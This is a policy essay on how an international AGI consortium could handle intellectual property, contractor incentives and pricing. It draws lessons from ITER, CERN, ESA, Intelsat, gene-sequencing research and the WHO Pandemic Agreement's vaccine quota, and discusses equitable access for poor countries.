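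The best argument for exclusive rights comes from American policy. Since the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, universities and many other recipients of federal research money have been able to own the resulting inventions and license them exclusively. Supporters of the law argued that government-owned inventions were going unused because no company would pay to finish them. That is a good argument for a promising molecule, where the laboratory work may cost much less than the trials that follow, but a poor one for a working AGI, since customers already pay for much weaker models as soon as developers offer access. The Act also lets the government require licences for other firms in some cases, such as when the owner isn't taking effective steps to put the invention to use. A consortium that granted any exclusive right should keep at least that power.

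### Why AGI is not like a drug

An exclusive licence for a drug covers one product in one part of medicine. Other treatments limit what the company can charge, and when the patent expires, other manufacturers can read it and make the drug. A company with an exclusive licence to AGI could use it to write software, draft contracts, design engines and look for drugs. If the consortium's members had banned frontier training elsewhere, there would be no legal substitute of similar quality. The company could also keep the weights secret after the licence expired, unless the consortium had kept its own working copy.

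The licensee could collect most of the profit from AGI without taking over every industry that uses it. Suppose clients will pay up to 90 for a contract that a law firm drafts with AGI. Running the model costs the licensee 10 and the firm's other costs are 30, which leaves a surplus of 50. If the licensee charges the firm 60 for access, it gets the whole surplus without employing any lawyers. It could do the same with architects and accountants by setting a different price for each profession.

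A cap on the price of access is not much use unless the licensee must also stay out of its customers' markets or give them the same service it gives itself. Without such a rule, the cap gives the licensee a reason to compete with its customers and sell them a worse service. If the cap is 20, for example, competition among law firms pushes the price of a contract down to about 50, and the licensee earns only 10. It could earn as much as 50 by drafting contracts itself and giving other firms a slow or outdated version of the model.

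The licensee could also use the AGI to develop its successor. If the licensee owned that successor, the consortium's ownership of the first model would soon matter very little. The Intelsat for AGI draft limits this danger by requiring members to get approval for training runs above 10^27 operations and to accept oversight, so that the new models can't meaningfully automate AI research. Any licence should also state who owns models the AGI helps create, including those below the threshold.

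### The clause in the Intelsat for AGI draft

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the consortium owns the intellectual property in its work, including the models. Passing intellectual property rights "(and the ability to commercialise)" to one or more private companies is a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes. Public ownership is a sensible default, but the treaty's wording leaves much open.

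The clause may not cover every licence. A government could argue that a licence passes no rights, because the consortium still owns the technology. The clause also mentions only private companies, so a state-owned national operator might fall outside it. Setting API prices isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could set them alone.

Ownership is unclear in some less central cases too. The contractor's engineers do most of the work, and the draft doesn't address the techniques they bring with them. It also doesn't specify who owns an invention that a customer makes with the model.

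The voting rule could make a bad licence very hard to reverse. The United States could pass major decisions alone at first, so it could give the commercial rights to an American company before most investors joined, unless the treaty required the founders' consent. If withdrawing the rights also took two thirds of the votes, the United States could then veto any withdrawal indefinitely. The simplest remedy is to make every licence expire after a short period unless a two-thirds vote renews it.

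### The contractor's conflict of interest

Every company that Forethought suggests as contractor sells its own AI. The draft has no rules on what the contractor earns or what else it may sell. The contractor would have to work for the consortium while protecting a business that the consortium threatens. It could assign its best engineers to its own products, or use what it learned from the project to improve them. It would know before its competitors what the new model could do. The members would also depend on its advice on whether the model was ready to release.

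The ban on outside frontier training worsens the conflict, because a leading developer would give up most of its existing business and would probably ask for commercial rights as compensation. Forethought hopes that much larger training runs would attract companies to the project, but their shareholders will also want money.

Letting the contractor buy equity, as Forethought's draft does, would help only a little. A contractor with 2% of the equity would gain two cents from each dollar of consortium profit, but would keep all of any dollar it diverted to its own products.

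A contractor paid a fixed fee has no stake in sales, so it loses no sales income when a model is delayed. Suppose safety staff want a six-month delay to a model that would bring in $1 trillion a year. A contractor with a 2% royalty would lose $10 billion, and one with an exclusive licence would lose $500 billion in revenue. But a contractor on a fixed fee keeps whatever it saves by cutting corners, possibly on testing. Reimbursing all its costs would remove that temptation but give it a reason to overspend. A better contract might combine a fixed fee with bonuses that depend on independent safety tests.

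The consortium may want to pay the contractor a small royalty, which would encourage it to make the model useful. The royalty should run for a set number of years from the date of release, so that delaying the release would postpone the contractor's income without shortening the royalty period.

A more direct way to deal with the conflict is to bar the contractor that trains the model, and its affiliates, from selling services based on it. The drawbacks are that the engineers would learn less from customers and the company would demand a larger fee. A weaker version would let a separate subsidiary sell products, with barriers to stop information passing between it and the contractor. Those barriers would be hard to maintain, because people change jobs and talk to former colleagues. CFG adds a useful rule that private companies could advise its laboratory but have no executive role.

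If the contractor sells products, competition rules are essential. Every firm should get the same version of the model on the same day and at the same price as the contractor's own product teams. The contractor should not be able to see its rivals' queries. National competition authorities may be reluctant to enforce these rules because their governments would share in the profit. The consortium would therefore need an independent auditor with access to its servers.

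Commercial pressure could weaken security too. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that firms wanting to sell a restricted technology to excluded countries tend to erode the restrictions, especially once the danger seems to have faded. Their example is Western export controls, which loosened after the Cold War. A contractor paid for each sale would have the same reason to press for more customers and fewer checks.

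Hiring two contractors would make the consortium less dependent on either and let it compare their work. But more people would know the secrets, and perhaps more would have access to the weights. If the consortium hires only one contractor, its own engineers should work inside the project from the beginning and have copies of the code and training records. Otherwise, it may be unable to dismiss the company in practice, even if the contract allows it.

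## How earlier joint projects assigned inventions and contracts

Governments have negotiated similar agreements before, to build machines that no country wanted to pay for alone. Those treaties had to settle who owned the resulting inventions and which countries' companies got the work.

### Unequal payments and equal access at ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Euratom contributes about 45% of the construction cost and the other six contribute about 9% each. Members provide most of this as components rather than cash, buying parts from their own industries and shipping them to the site.

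The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) reproduces the founding treaty. In the preamble, the members agree to share scientific and technological benefits equally for fusion research, and other benefits "on an equitable basis". An annex on intellectual property turns this wording, which sounds as vague as MAGIC's promise, into rules.

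A member, or a company working for it, owns what it invents. The ITER organisation owns what its staff invent, including staff on loan from members. Owners must then license their inventions to the other members, on terms that depend on the use:

- For publicly funded fusion research, the licence is free, non-exclusive and irrevocable, and each member can pass it on to laboratories in its own territory.
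- For commercial fusion, members have a right to a non-exclusive licence on terms at least as good as the owner gives anybody else. The owner can charge for it.
- For uses outside fusion, the annex only encourages the owner to make deals.

If a French company working for ITER invents a better joint for superconducting cables, an Indian university can use it in fusion experiments for free, even though India pays a fifth of what Euratom pays. An Indian company that wants to build fusion power plants may have to pay, but on terms no worse than a Japanese company gets. An Indian maker of hospital scanners has no right to a licence.

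The commercial rule is weaker than it looks because it guarantees equal terms but doesn't set a price. If the French company built reactors itself and licensed nobody else, there would be no other licence to compare its terms with, and it could demand a high price.

Suppliers also bring technology they already own, which the annex calls background intellectual property. They keep ownership, but if the project needs the technology, the other members get a free licence to use it for public fusion research. The exception is trade secrets, which the ITER organisation can use free of charge to build, run and repair the reactor. For these, the members get only a promise of "best efforts" to sell them a licence or the finished part.

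These duties would have little effect unless suppliers accepted them too, so ITER and its members have to write matching terms into their contracts, as ITER's *Intellectual property* explains. A model contract from Fusion for Energy, the agency that buys components on Europe's behalf, requires the supplier to license its background technology to ITER and the members on request.

The treaty lets any member except Euratom, the host, leave after the first ten years, but a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. All licences remain in force, so it keeps the licences it holds and can't withdraw those it granted on its own inventions. Companies from non-member countries can get licences only under rules that the members adopt unanimously.

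Euratom gave up fairly little by granting equal access, because Europe can still use an invention after an Indian laboratory starts using it. Sharing will mean giving up more once the two sides compete for customers, which they don't yet do. Nobody sells fusion power, and ITER's 2024 schedule has research operations starting in 2034. The research licences have been in use for nearly two decades, but the commercial ones are largely untested.

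### CERN's duty to publish

CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to national income and have one vote each. Its 1953 convention bars it from work for military purposes and requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical results or make them generally available. A country that pays nothing can read the same papers as Germany, one of the largest contributors. Members accept this partly because measuring a new particle has no obvious commercial use.

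The World Wide Web, a by-product of CERN's work, turned out to have commercial value. Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer at CERN, proposed it in 1989 as a way for physicists to find one another's documents. On 30 April 1993 CERN gave up its rights in the basic Web software and let anyone use, copy and change it. Earlier that year the University of Minnesota had announced fees for some users of Gopher, a rival system, and people had begun to worry about relying on it. CERN's decision removed that worry about the Web. It is hard to know how much the decision contributed to the Web's later growth, because Mosaic, the first widely popular graphical browser, came out the same year.

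CERN never received royalties from the Web, and many of the largest fortunes made from it went to companies in the United States, which isn't a member. European taxpayers got the Web on the same terms as everybody else. I think CERN made the right choice, because the public benefit was enormous and a fee might have killed the Web. But a finance ministry that has just put $21 billion into an AGI consortium will notice that companies in a non-member country profited so much.

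CERN keeps the rights to much of the hardware and software that its staff develop, and licenses some of it to companies. Its Medipix chips, which count individual particles of radiation, are now used in medical X-ray scanners. The income from such licences is tiny compared with CERN's budget, so openness costs its members little revenue. An AGI consortium that made the equivalent of CERN's 1993 decision to put the web's software in the public domain would give up its main source of income.

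### Whose companies get the work

A project that makes no profit can still give its members something for their money, namely contracts for their companies. The European Space Agency (ESA) does this by formula. Its 1975 convention defines a return coefficient for each country:

return coefficient = share of the value of ESA's contracts ÷ share of the contributions

If a country pays 10% of the contributions and its firms win 8% of the contracts, its coefficient is 0.8. The convention's ideal is a coefficient of 1 for every country. ESA also weights contracts by their technological interest, so it can't compensate a country that wanted satellite work by giving its firms construction contracts.

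Suppose a firm in country A offers to build a component for €100 million and a firm in country B offers to build it for €115 million. If B's coefficient is too low, ESA may choose B's firm, which adds €15 million to the project's cost. If B contributes 10% of the budget, it bears only €1.5 million of the extra cost, while its firm gets the whole contract. B therefore has good reason to defend the rule, even though the members as a group lose.

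The rule can also split production among more factories than the work needs. Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, blamed the rule for fragmenting the space industry and recommended phasing it out. The total cost is hard to measure, because ESA might have a much smaller budget without the rule. Governments choose how much to contribute to many of ESA's programmes, including launchers, and ministers can more easily defend a payment that supports jobs in their own country.

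CERN has a gentler rule. If the lowest bid comes from a country that already has plenty of contracts, a firm from a country with too few can win by matching the price, provided its own bid was within 20% of the lowest. In the example, B's firm could win the work for €100 million. The rule costs CERN almost nothing at first, but firms in A may eventually stop making an effort with bids that others are allowed to match.

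Intelsat moved away from awarding contracts by national share. Under the 1964 treaty, it was to spread contracts roughly in proportion to members' quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. The permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* dropped the quota rule. It required open international tenders, with contracts going to the bid that best combined quality, price and delivery time, and ties broken in whatever way would stimulate worldwide competition. American companies won the main contracts for the early generations of satellites, so European members paid for a lot of American engineering, but they got working satellites at prices that bidders from any country could try to beat.

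ESA and Intelsat usually left ownership of inventions with the contractor and took a right to use them. ESA's convention requires it to secure access to these inventions for the states that take part in a programme. It also lets members and their companies use ESA-owned inventions free of charge for their own purposes. Intelsat's 1971 operating agreement required the organisation to acquire only the rights it needed, and on a non-exclusive basis when a contractor did the work. Members and companies in their countries could use the resulting inventions free in connection with Intelsat's satellites and ground stations, but had to agree fair and reasonable terms with the owner for any other purpose. ITER similarly allowed free use within the project and charges outside it.

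Intelsat might also have found it hard to replace COMSAT, the American company that managed the system from the start and negotiated most of Intelsat's contracts. The 1971 agreement kept COMSAT on, but only until the end of the sixth year. Within a year of the agreement taking effect, the board had to begin a study of permanent management, with reports from at least three outside consultants. A director general employed by Intelsat would then take charge a year before COMSAT's contract ended, or by the end of 1976 if that was sooner. An AGI consortium could set a similar date for its own staff to take over from a contractor, but it would need a much shorter timetable, since six years is several generations of AI models.

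### What exclusive rights did to gene research

None of these treaties gave one company an exclusive right to the main technology, so they provide little evidence about the effects of such a right. Research on the human genome provides some evidence, because a private company and a public project raced to sequence the same genes and released their results on different terms.

The public Human Genome Project put its sequences online for anyone to use. Celera, a private company, finished a draft genome in 2001 and sold access to its data. Academic researchers could see the sequences for free if they agreed not to redistribute them, but anyone who wanted to make a product had to negotiate a licence. Celera's restrictions on a gene no longer had any effect once the public project had sequenced the same gene, and by 2003 it had sequenced all of them.

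Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this to estimate the effect of the restrictions. Williams counted later scientific papers about each gene, discoveries linking it to human traits and diseases, and diagnostic tests that used it. By 2009 a test existed for about 3% of the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001, compared with about 5% of the genes that the public project had sequenced that year.

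That gap could be misleading if the public project had dealt with the most interesting genes first. Williams also followed individual genes over time to see whether research on them increased once they became free. She then compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Overall, the restrictions seem to have reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. They lasted two years at most, but the genes they had covered were still behind at the end of the decade.

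Patents on genes appear to have had no such effect. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams compared genes in successful American patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used differences in leniency between patent examiners. Chance largely determines which examiner gets an application, so a gene with a lenient examiner was more likely to be patented for reasons unrelated to its promise. By either method, patents made no important difference on average to later papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests.

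Disclosure most likely explains the difference. A patent application must describe the invention publicly, so any scientist could read the sequence and work on it, and patent owners rarely sued academics. Celera controlled access to the data itself, so researchers had to accept its terms before starting, when nobody could tell whether the work would lead to a product or what Celera would then charge. The two studies also made different comparisons. Williams compared restricted data with entirely free data, whereas the other study's comparison group was genes in rejected applications, which may still have been covered by somebody else's patent.

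AGI is much more like Celera's database than a patented gene, because a company with an exclusive licence would keep the weights secret and decide who could use the model and for what. An expiry date might not undo the harm quickly, given how long research on Celera's genes lagged. I wouldn't apply the 20–30% figure to AGI, though. It measures how much less work people did on Celera's genes than on free ones, and some researchers probably switched to free genes, so research as a whole fell by less. If a consortium had a monopoly on AGI, its customers couldn't switch to anything nearly as good. But a licensee that earned money from every user would have a strong reason to attract them.

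Neither study measures whether the hope of exclusive rights made the original discovery happen sooner. Celera's entry is widely thought to have sped up the public project, which would count in favour of its business model. This argument is weaker for a consortium, because governments would already have paid for the AI model.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The most recent joint project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is about AI itself. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026).

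The laboratory will be a non-profit. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that private partners have committed €800 million over five years, while public partners provide computing time. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, describes an open laboratory that will study new AI architectures, such as models of the physical world, with 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, which is useful for research but far too few to compete with the largest American companies in training frontier models.

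EFAI's founders do not appear to have published any terms on who will own the laboratory's inventions, what it must publish, or what commercial rights its private partners will have. The laboratory already has an advisory committee, which includes the Polish computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

Calling a laboratory "non-profit" or "open" doesn't settle these questions. A non-profit can give a sponsor an exclusive licence, as universities often do, and an open laboratory might publish its papers but keep its code and weights. A plan from earlier in the year suggests that commercial rights will matter. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, described a European Frontier AI initiative, possibly EFAI's forerunner, as a non-profit laboratory for pre-commercial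 research that was also meant to make spin-out companies possible. A spin-out needs rights to the technology, and its investors will often want those rights to be exclusive. CFG's *frontier ai initiative*, a comment on that plan, noted that intellectual property in a project with several contributors would need careful management.

What the partners should get depends partly on the value of the public contribution. At an illustrative price of €2 per GPU-hour, 100 million hours are worth €200 million a year, while the private commitments average €160 million. On those figures, the public would be paying for more than half of the laboratory and would have a good case for at least what ITER's members have: a free licence for public research and commercial licences on equal terms. The governments should settle this before the laboratory opens, because partners will be much harder to bargain with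 once their engineers have helped to make a discovery.

### Using these rules for AGI

Under ITER's rules, the inventor owns an invention and every member can use it, which looks like a good starting point for an AGI consortium. ITER's members include the United States and Russia and pay very different amounts, yet they agreed on equal research rights. But the rules treat research, commercial fusion and other uses differently, and a similar distinction for AGI would be as hard to police as licences split by field. A free research licence would let a member do most of what the consortium hopes to charge for, unless the consortium ran the model itself and checked how people used it.

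The exception for trade secrets would be a bigger problem. It matters only moderately for a reactor, because a member can buy a part without knowing how the supplier makes it. In AI, trade secrets are most of what a contractor brings. If a consortium copied ITER's annex, it could use the contractor's secret methods to build and run the model, but members who wanted to use those methods themselves would have only a promise of best efforts. The consortium's own licence should go further than ITER's and survive a change of contractor, but individual members probably don't need one.

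Irrevocable licences protect a small member from a large one that changes its mind, which is what an American ally would want. But if such licences covered model weights, a member could lawfully go on running the model after it left the consortium or its government fell in a coup. A right to continued service from data centres that the consortium controls would be safer, with the consortium allowed to withdraw that service only on grounds listed in the treaty.

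Timing may partly explain why the older projects' terms were so generous. When ITER's members signed in 2006, commercial fusion was decades away and nobody knew whose companies would benefit, so equal terms made sense for all of them. CERN's founders didn't expect to sell anything. An AGI consortium could have paying customers on the day it releases its model. The United States can already guess fairly well which companies would do best, so it has less reason to accept equal terms.

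A consortium has less need of ESA's rule on contracts, because it can pay its members in cash. A chip-making country would get plenty of orders without the rule. New Zealand would struggle to supply $5 billion of what a training run needs, and building a data centre there just to give it a share of the contracts would be wasteful. Open tenders, perhaps with a right to match the lowest bid, as at CERN, would leave more profit to share. Security would limit how open the tenders could be, since the consortium couldn't buy chips or hire guards from just any supplier.

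ITER's treaty also does not require members to transfer technology contrary to their national export controls, an exception that would be dangerous in an AGI agreement. ITER's members could accept it because fusion research involves few export-controlled secrets. The United States already controls exports of advanced AI chips, and it could extend those controls to model weights and the know-how behind them. If an AGI treaty included ITER's clause, the United States could then lawfully withhold nearly everything its partners had paid for. An ally should ask for a narrower exception that the American government can't widen by changing its own regulations.

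## Commercial pricing and equitable access

Whoever holds the right to sell AGI has to set a price, and the consortium's members will have conflicting goals for it. A high price repays investors and helps to pay for the next training run. But once the model works, serving one more person takes only some computing time, so a high price turns away people whom the consortium could serve at little extra cost.

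Suppose an AI service costs $2 per person per month to run. In a rich country, 10 million people would each pay up to $50 a month for it. In a poor country, 30 million people would pay up to $6, and another 10 million only up to $1.

If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit by charging $50. It then makes $48 on each of 10 million customers, or $480 million a month. Nobody in the poor country gets the service, although 30 million people there would pay three times what it costs to serve them. With differential pricing, the seller can charge $50 in the rich country and $6 in the poor one. Those 30 million people become customers, the seller makes another $120 million a month, and customers in the rich country pay no more than before.

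Two profitable prices still leave out the 10 million people who can pay only $1. The seller could reach them by charging everyone in the poor country $1 and covering the loss with profit from the rich one, which is a cross-subsidy. Its profit would fall by $160 million, to $440 million. But $150 million of that reduction would go to people who would have paid $6. If the seller could identify the poorest customers and charge only them $1, reaching them would cost $10 million.

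| Price in the rich country | Price in the poor country | People served | Monthly profit before training costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | 10 million | $480 million |
| $6 | $6 | 40 million | $160 million |
| $50 | $6 | 40 million | $600 million |
| $50 | $1 | 50 million | $440 million |
| $50 | $6, or $1 for the poorest | 50 million | $590 million |

If repaying the training costs takes $400 million a month, the project can afford the cross-subsidy but not a price of $6 everywhere.

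Differential pricing doesn't always reach more people. Suppose 150 million people in the poor country, rather than 30 million, could pay $6. The seller's best single price would then be $6, which brings in $640 million. Letting the seller charge two prices would raise the rich country's price to $50, which would benefit investors but add no customers.

### Resale and scarce chips

The discount also has to be limited to customers in the poor country. Every rich customer who finds a way to pay $6 instead of $50 costs the seller $44. The poor country brings in $120 million, so the discount starts losing money once about 2.7 million rich customers, or 27% of them, have switched. A seller that expected more than that to switch would withdraw the discount.

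Some AI products are harder to resell than others. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper ChatGPT subscription in India for 399 rupees a month, about $4.60, when its standard paid plan cost $20 in the United States. A personal subscription with usage limits is awkward to resell. API access is much easier to resell, because a company can buy it in one country and pass requests through from anywhere. To limit resale, a consortium could check customers' identities and cap how much each one buys at the low price.

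Exports of work done with discounted AGI would be harder to regulate. An accounting firm in Nairobi with cheap AGI could do the books of companies in London, and the consortium would lose London customers who would have paid full price. Banning such exports would protect those sales, but many poor countries have become richer through exports. A better compromise might be to charge each firm a low price up to a generous usage limit and the full price above it.

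Scarce computing power is the other problem. The $2 running cost applies only if the seller has spare chips. If its data centres can serve only 10 million people, every customer who pays $6 takes the place of one who would pay $50, so the seller loses $44 on each discounted sale. Computing power for AGI could easily stay this scarce for years, because a firm that can use AGI for almost any job might want to run thousands of copies. Selling discounted access when chips would otherwise be idle would help a little. OpenAI and Anthropic already charge half price for API requests that can wait up to 24 hours, a delay that would suit a survey of crop disease but not a doctor with a patient in the room.

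### Intelsat's equal charges

Intelsat's 1971 treaty required the rate for each type of use to be "the same for all applicants", so a Pacific island paid the same as the United States for the same capacity. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) explains that busy routes arguably subsidised quiet ones as a result. *Back to the Future* (Jakhu, Dasgupta and Freeland, 2020) reports that Intelsat's customers included more than 200 states and territories, and recommends the model for new satellite services, partly because Intelsat still made a profit.

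That profit was larger than you would expect from the rules, which tied the return to the cost of borrowing. The return averaged 15.9% a year from 1973 to 1991, according to the White House's mid-1990s paper *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services*.

Intelsat's equal charges did not guarantee equal prices for callers, because it mostly sold capacity to one operator in each country, typically the state telephone company, which could add its own margin. An AGI consortium could have the same problem if it passed its model to licensed national entities that sell API access, an option described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Those entities could keep a discount meant for schools as profit.

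It is also unclear how much the quiet routes cost to serve. Once a satellite is in orbit, serving one more place within its range costs almost nothing. Katkin reports that competitors often seemed to envy the routes that only Intelsat served, which produced about 8% of its revenue from traffic to and from the United States. The White House paper raises the possibility that the subsidy did not run in the intended direction.

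The arrangement depended on Intelsat having few rivals. Suppose 90% of traffic is on busy routes that cost 6 per unit, and the rest is on quiet routes that cost 26. A uniform charge of 8 covers the total cost. But a rival that serves only the busy routes can charge 7 and make a profit. If Intelsat matches that price everywhere, it takes in 70 for every 80 it spends. If it doesn't, it loses the customers whose payments subsidized the quiet routes.

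The treaty let Intelsat object to rival systems that would do it "significant economic harm", but Intelsat probably had no means of enforcing an objection. In 1984 President Reagan declared that competing satellites were in the American national interest. All 108 other members backed a resolution urging states not to take part in competing transatlantic systems, but the United States licensed them anyway. The first private American competitor launched a satellite in 1988, the year the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened. By 1996 cables carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic on American overseas routes as satellites did.

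Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its charges. As Forethought explains, the ban on price discrimination extended these cuts to developing countries, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. For some years, this helped poor countries that had no alternative supplier. But rich members earned less from routes where Intelsat had no rival, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to care about goodwill in poor countries.

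Inflexible pricing was one of several causes of Intelsat's privatisation, and it came first when the board listed seven reasons why the old structure couldn't last. Competitors also complained that Intelsat paid no tax and was immune from lawsuits, and its managers wanted easier access to capital. The members resolved in 1999 to turn Intelsat into a company. In 2000 the American Congress passed a law that threatened to cut Intelsat off from much of the American market if it delayed, and the new company took over the satellites in July 2001.

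The new company could charge whatever customers would pay, except in places that depended on it. Sixty-nine countries qualified for protection because they were very poor or had few telephones, and others because they had no alternative supplier. The company promised not to raise rates for any of these countries before 2013.

But a frozen price is a weak promise when costs are falling. If costs fall by 4% a year, after twelve years a customer with a frozen price will be paying about 63% more than one whose price follows costs. American regulators did require annual cuts of 4% for some services on routes without competition. In AI the promise would be nearly worthless. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell 280-fold in about two years. A consortium should therefore promise poor countries a price that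 is a fraction of what rich customers are paying at the time for the same version of the model.

A small treaty body, ITSO, remained to monitor the company's promises. In 2005 it had four professional staff, who worked in an office inside the company's headquarters. ITSO's *Coordinator Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2026) still discusses how to make the company provide the minimum funding ITSO needs.

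An AGI consortium with an enforced monopoly could sustain a cross-subsidy longer than Intelsat did. If the monopoly might fail, the members should decide in advance who will pay for access afterwards.

### Discounts, subsidies and reserved capacity

The most obvious tool is a price that rises with national income. If Americans pay $50 and the price is proportional to average income, Brazilians pay about $6 and Indians about $1.60, which is less than the $2 running cost in the earlier example. So either the price needs a floor at running cost or somebody has to cover the difference.

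It is better for prices to rise gradually with a country's average income than to jump at a cut-off. To qualify as low-income under the Intelsat scheme, a country needed an average income of no more than $755 in 2000. Katkin points out that this excluded Bolivia, at about $950, and Kiribati, at about $830. National averages also hide differences within countries, so a bank in Mumbai would pay less than a poor family in Mississippi. The consortium could limit the lowest prices to individuals, small firms and public services, though this would require more paperwork.

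Subsidies can replace low prices. The White House economists preferred giving poor countries cash to distorting the satellite market, because governments could judge for themselves how much they valued a connection. If donors insisted on supporting connections, they preferred earmarked cash or a fund that bought service from the most efficient provider. The United States did something similar for rural telephones after 1996, when it required every interstate carrier to pay into a common fund. A common fund would suit an AGI market with several sellers, since no seller could undercut the others by refusing to serve the poor.

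Free access may sometimes do more good than cash, even for the last 10 million people in the example, who value the service at $1 when it costs $2 to provide. Those figures favour cash, but what people can pay is a poor guide to what they need. A parent with only $1 to spend on a diagnosis may still value it more than anything else in the household budget. Some uses, such as spotting an epidemic early, also help people who don't pay. The case for free access is stronger where the government would keep the cash for itself.

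When chips are scarce, neither a discount nor a subsidy guarantees service, because the seller can serve low-paying customers last. The consortium could instead reserve, say, 5% of its computing hours for poor countries and sell any hours they don't use. The treaty would have to specify hours on the current model, since the host would otherwise have a reason to offer an older one.

Free use for schools, hospitals and research is popular in principle, but somebody has to decide whether private hospital chains and drug companies' research qualify. It would often be simpler for the consortium to do the work once and publish the result. A good set of mathematics lessons in Hausa, or a list of promising malaria drugs, costs the same to produce however many people use it, and nobody can undercut the consortium's prices by reselling what is already free to everyone. Ho and colleagues suggest that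 their Frontier AI Collaborative could do such work in partnership with local businesses, charities and governments.

### A quota in kind

A quota in kind gives poor countries a fixed share of output instead of money or a discount. The best-known current example is in the Pandemic Agreement, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted on 20 May 2025. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, manufacturers that join the system would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10% of their output, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The supplies would be distributed according to risk and need. If a factory made 50 million doses a month, WHO would get at least 5 million free and could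 buy the rest of its 10 million.

The words "as they produce them" matter because a buyer with money still can't get a product that has sold out. In 2021 COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid vaccines, had funds but waited for doses behind rich countries that had ordered first. For AGI, the equivalent of the vaccine quota would be a share of each month's computing hours on the newest model, half of it free and half at running cost. This share would be expensive to provide while chips were scarce, but that is when poor countries would most need a guarantee.

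No manufacturer owes WHO anything under the agreement yet. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on how the system will work, and they missed the original deadline of May 2026. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (13 November 2026). In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported that September's talks moved closer to agreement but didn't settle which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, or how to set up the advisory group.

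These details will determine whether the 20% quota binds companies. If a company can download a sequence anonymously, it can develop a vaccine without accepting the quota. A consortium would be in a stronger position than WHO because nobody could use its model without permission, so it could write the quota into every licence. But it would have to define its terms just as carefully, because a seller that owed 10% of its "capacity" might count old chips or off-peak hours.

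The country where the largest producers are based also has to accept the quota. The United States, where several of the biggest vaccine companies are based, left WHO in January 2026 and had already said that the agreement would not bind it. The United States would be the largest member of most proposed AGI consortia, and much of the cost of a quota would come out of its share of the profit.

### Would markets do it anyway?

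All this effort would be unnecessary if AI spread to poor countries by itself, and Dennis and colleagues give some reasons to expect that it will. Software generally spreads more easily than physical technology, the leading chatbots are already available in most countries, and growing populations make developing countries attractive markets. OpenAI reported that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

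Other figures are less encouraging. Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the South, and that the gap had widened since the first half of the year. The gap can widen even when use grows quickly in poor countries. A country that goes from 2% to 6% triples its use but falls further behind one that goes from 20% to 30%. Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for the size of the country's working-age population, while people in India used it only 0.27 times as much as expected.

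These figures probably understate the difference. A student who asks a free chatbot one question a week and an engineer who runs a dozen AI agents all day may each count as one user.

The fall in prices also applies mainly to older capabilities. In March 2025 OpenAI launched o1-pro, then one of its most capable models, at $600 for about 750,000 words of output. Customers who wait a year or two can usually get similar performance for a small fraction of the launch price. The wait matters little for uses such as homework tutoring, but a lot for a software firm whose competitors already have the new model.

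Openly released models give people access sooner. According to Microsoft, people in Africa used the Chinese company DeepSeek's free models two to four times as much as people in other regions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open release lets communities in developing regions study and adapt advanced AI as well as use it, but that developers should weigh this benefit against the added risk of releasing each model.

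The market objection is fairly strong against subsidising ordinary chatbots but much weaker for AGI from a consortium with a monopoly. Prices have fallen because companies compete and some of them give their models away. A consortium that banned frontier training elsewhere would remove most of the pressure to cut prices, so today's falling prices wouldn't justify doing nothing about its own prices.

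### What access needs

Even a free model can't help people who lack electricity or internet access. About 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's communications agency, estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, but only 23% in low-income countries. Mobile coverage is no longer the main obstacle. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, found in 2025 that 4% of the world's population lived out of range of mobile broadband, while 38% lived within range but didn't use it. Many of them can't afford a phone or don't know how to use the internet.

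Skills affect how much people gain once they are connected. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4. It had no detectable effect on average, but owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. A better model might give better advice, but owners would still have to choose which advice to follow, and those who are struggling may not have the money to act on it.

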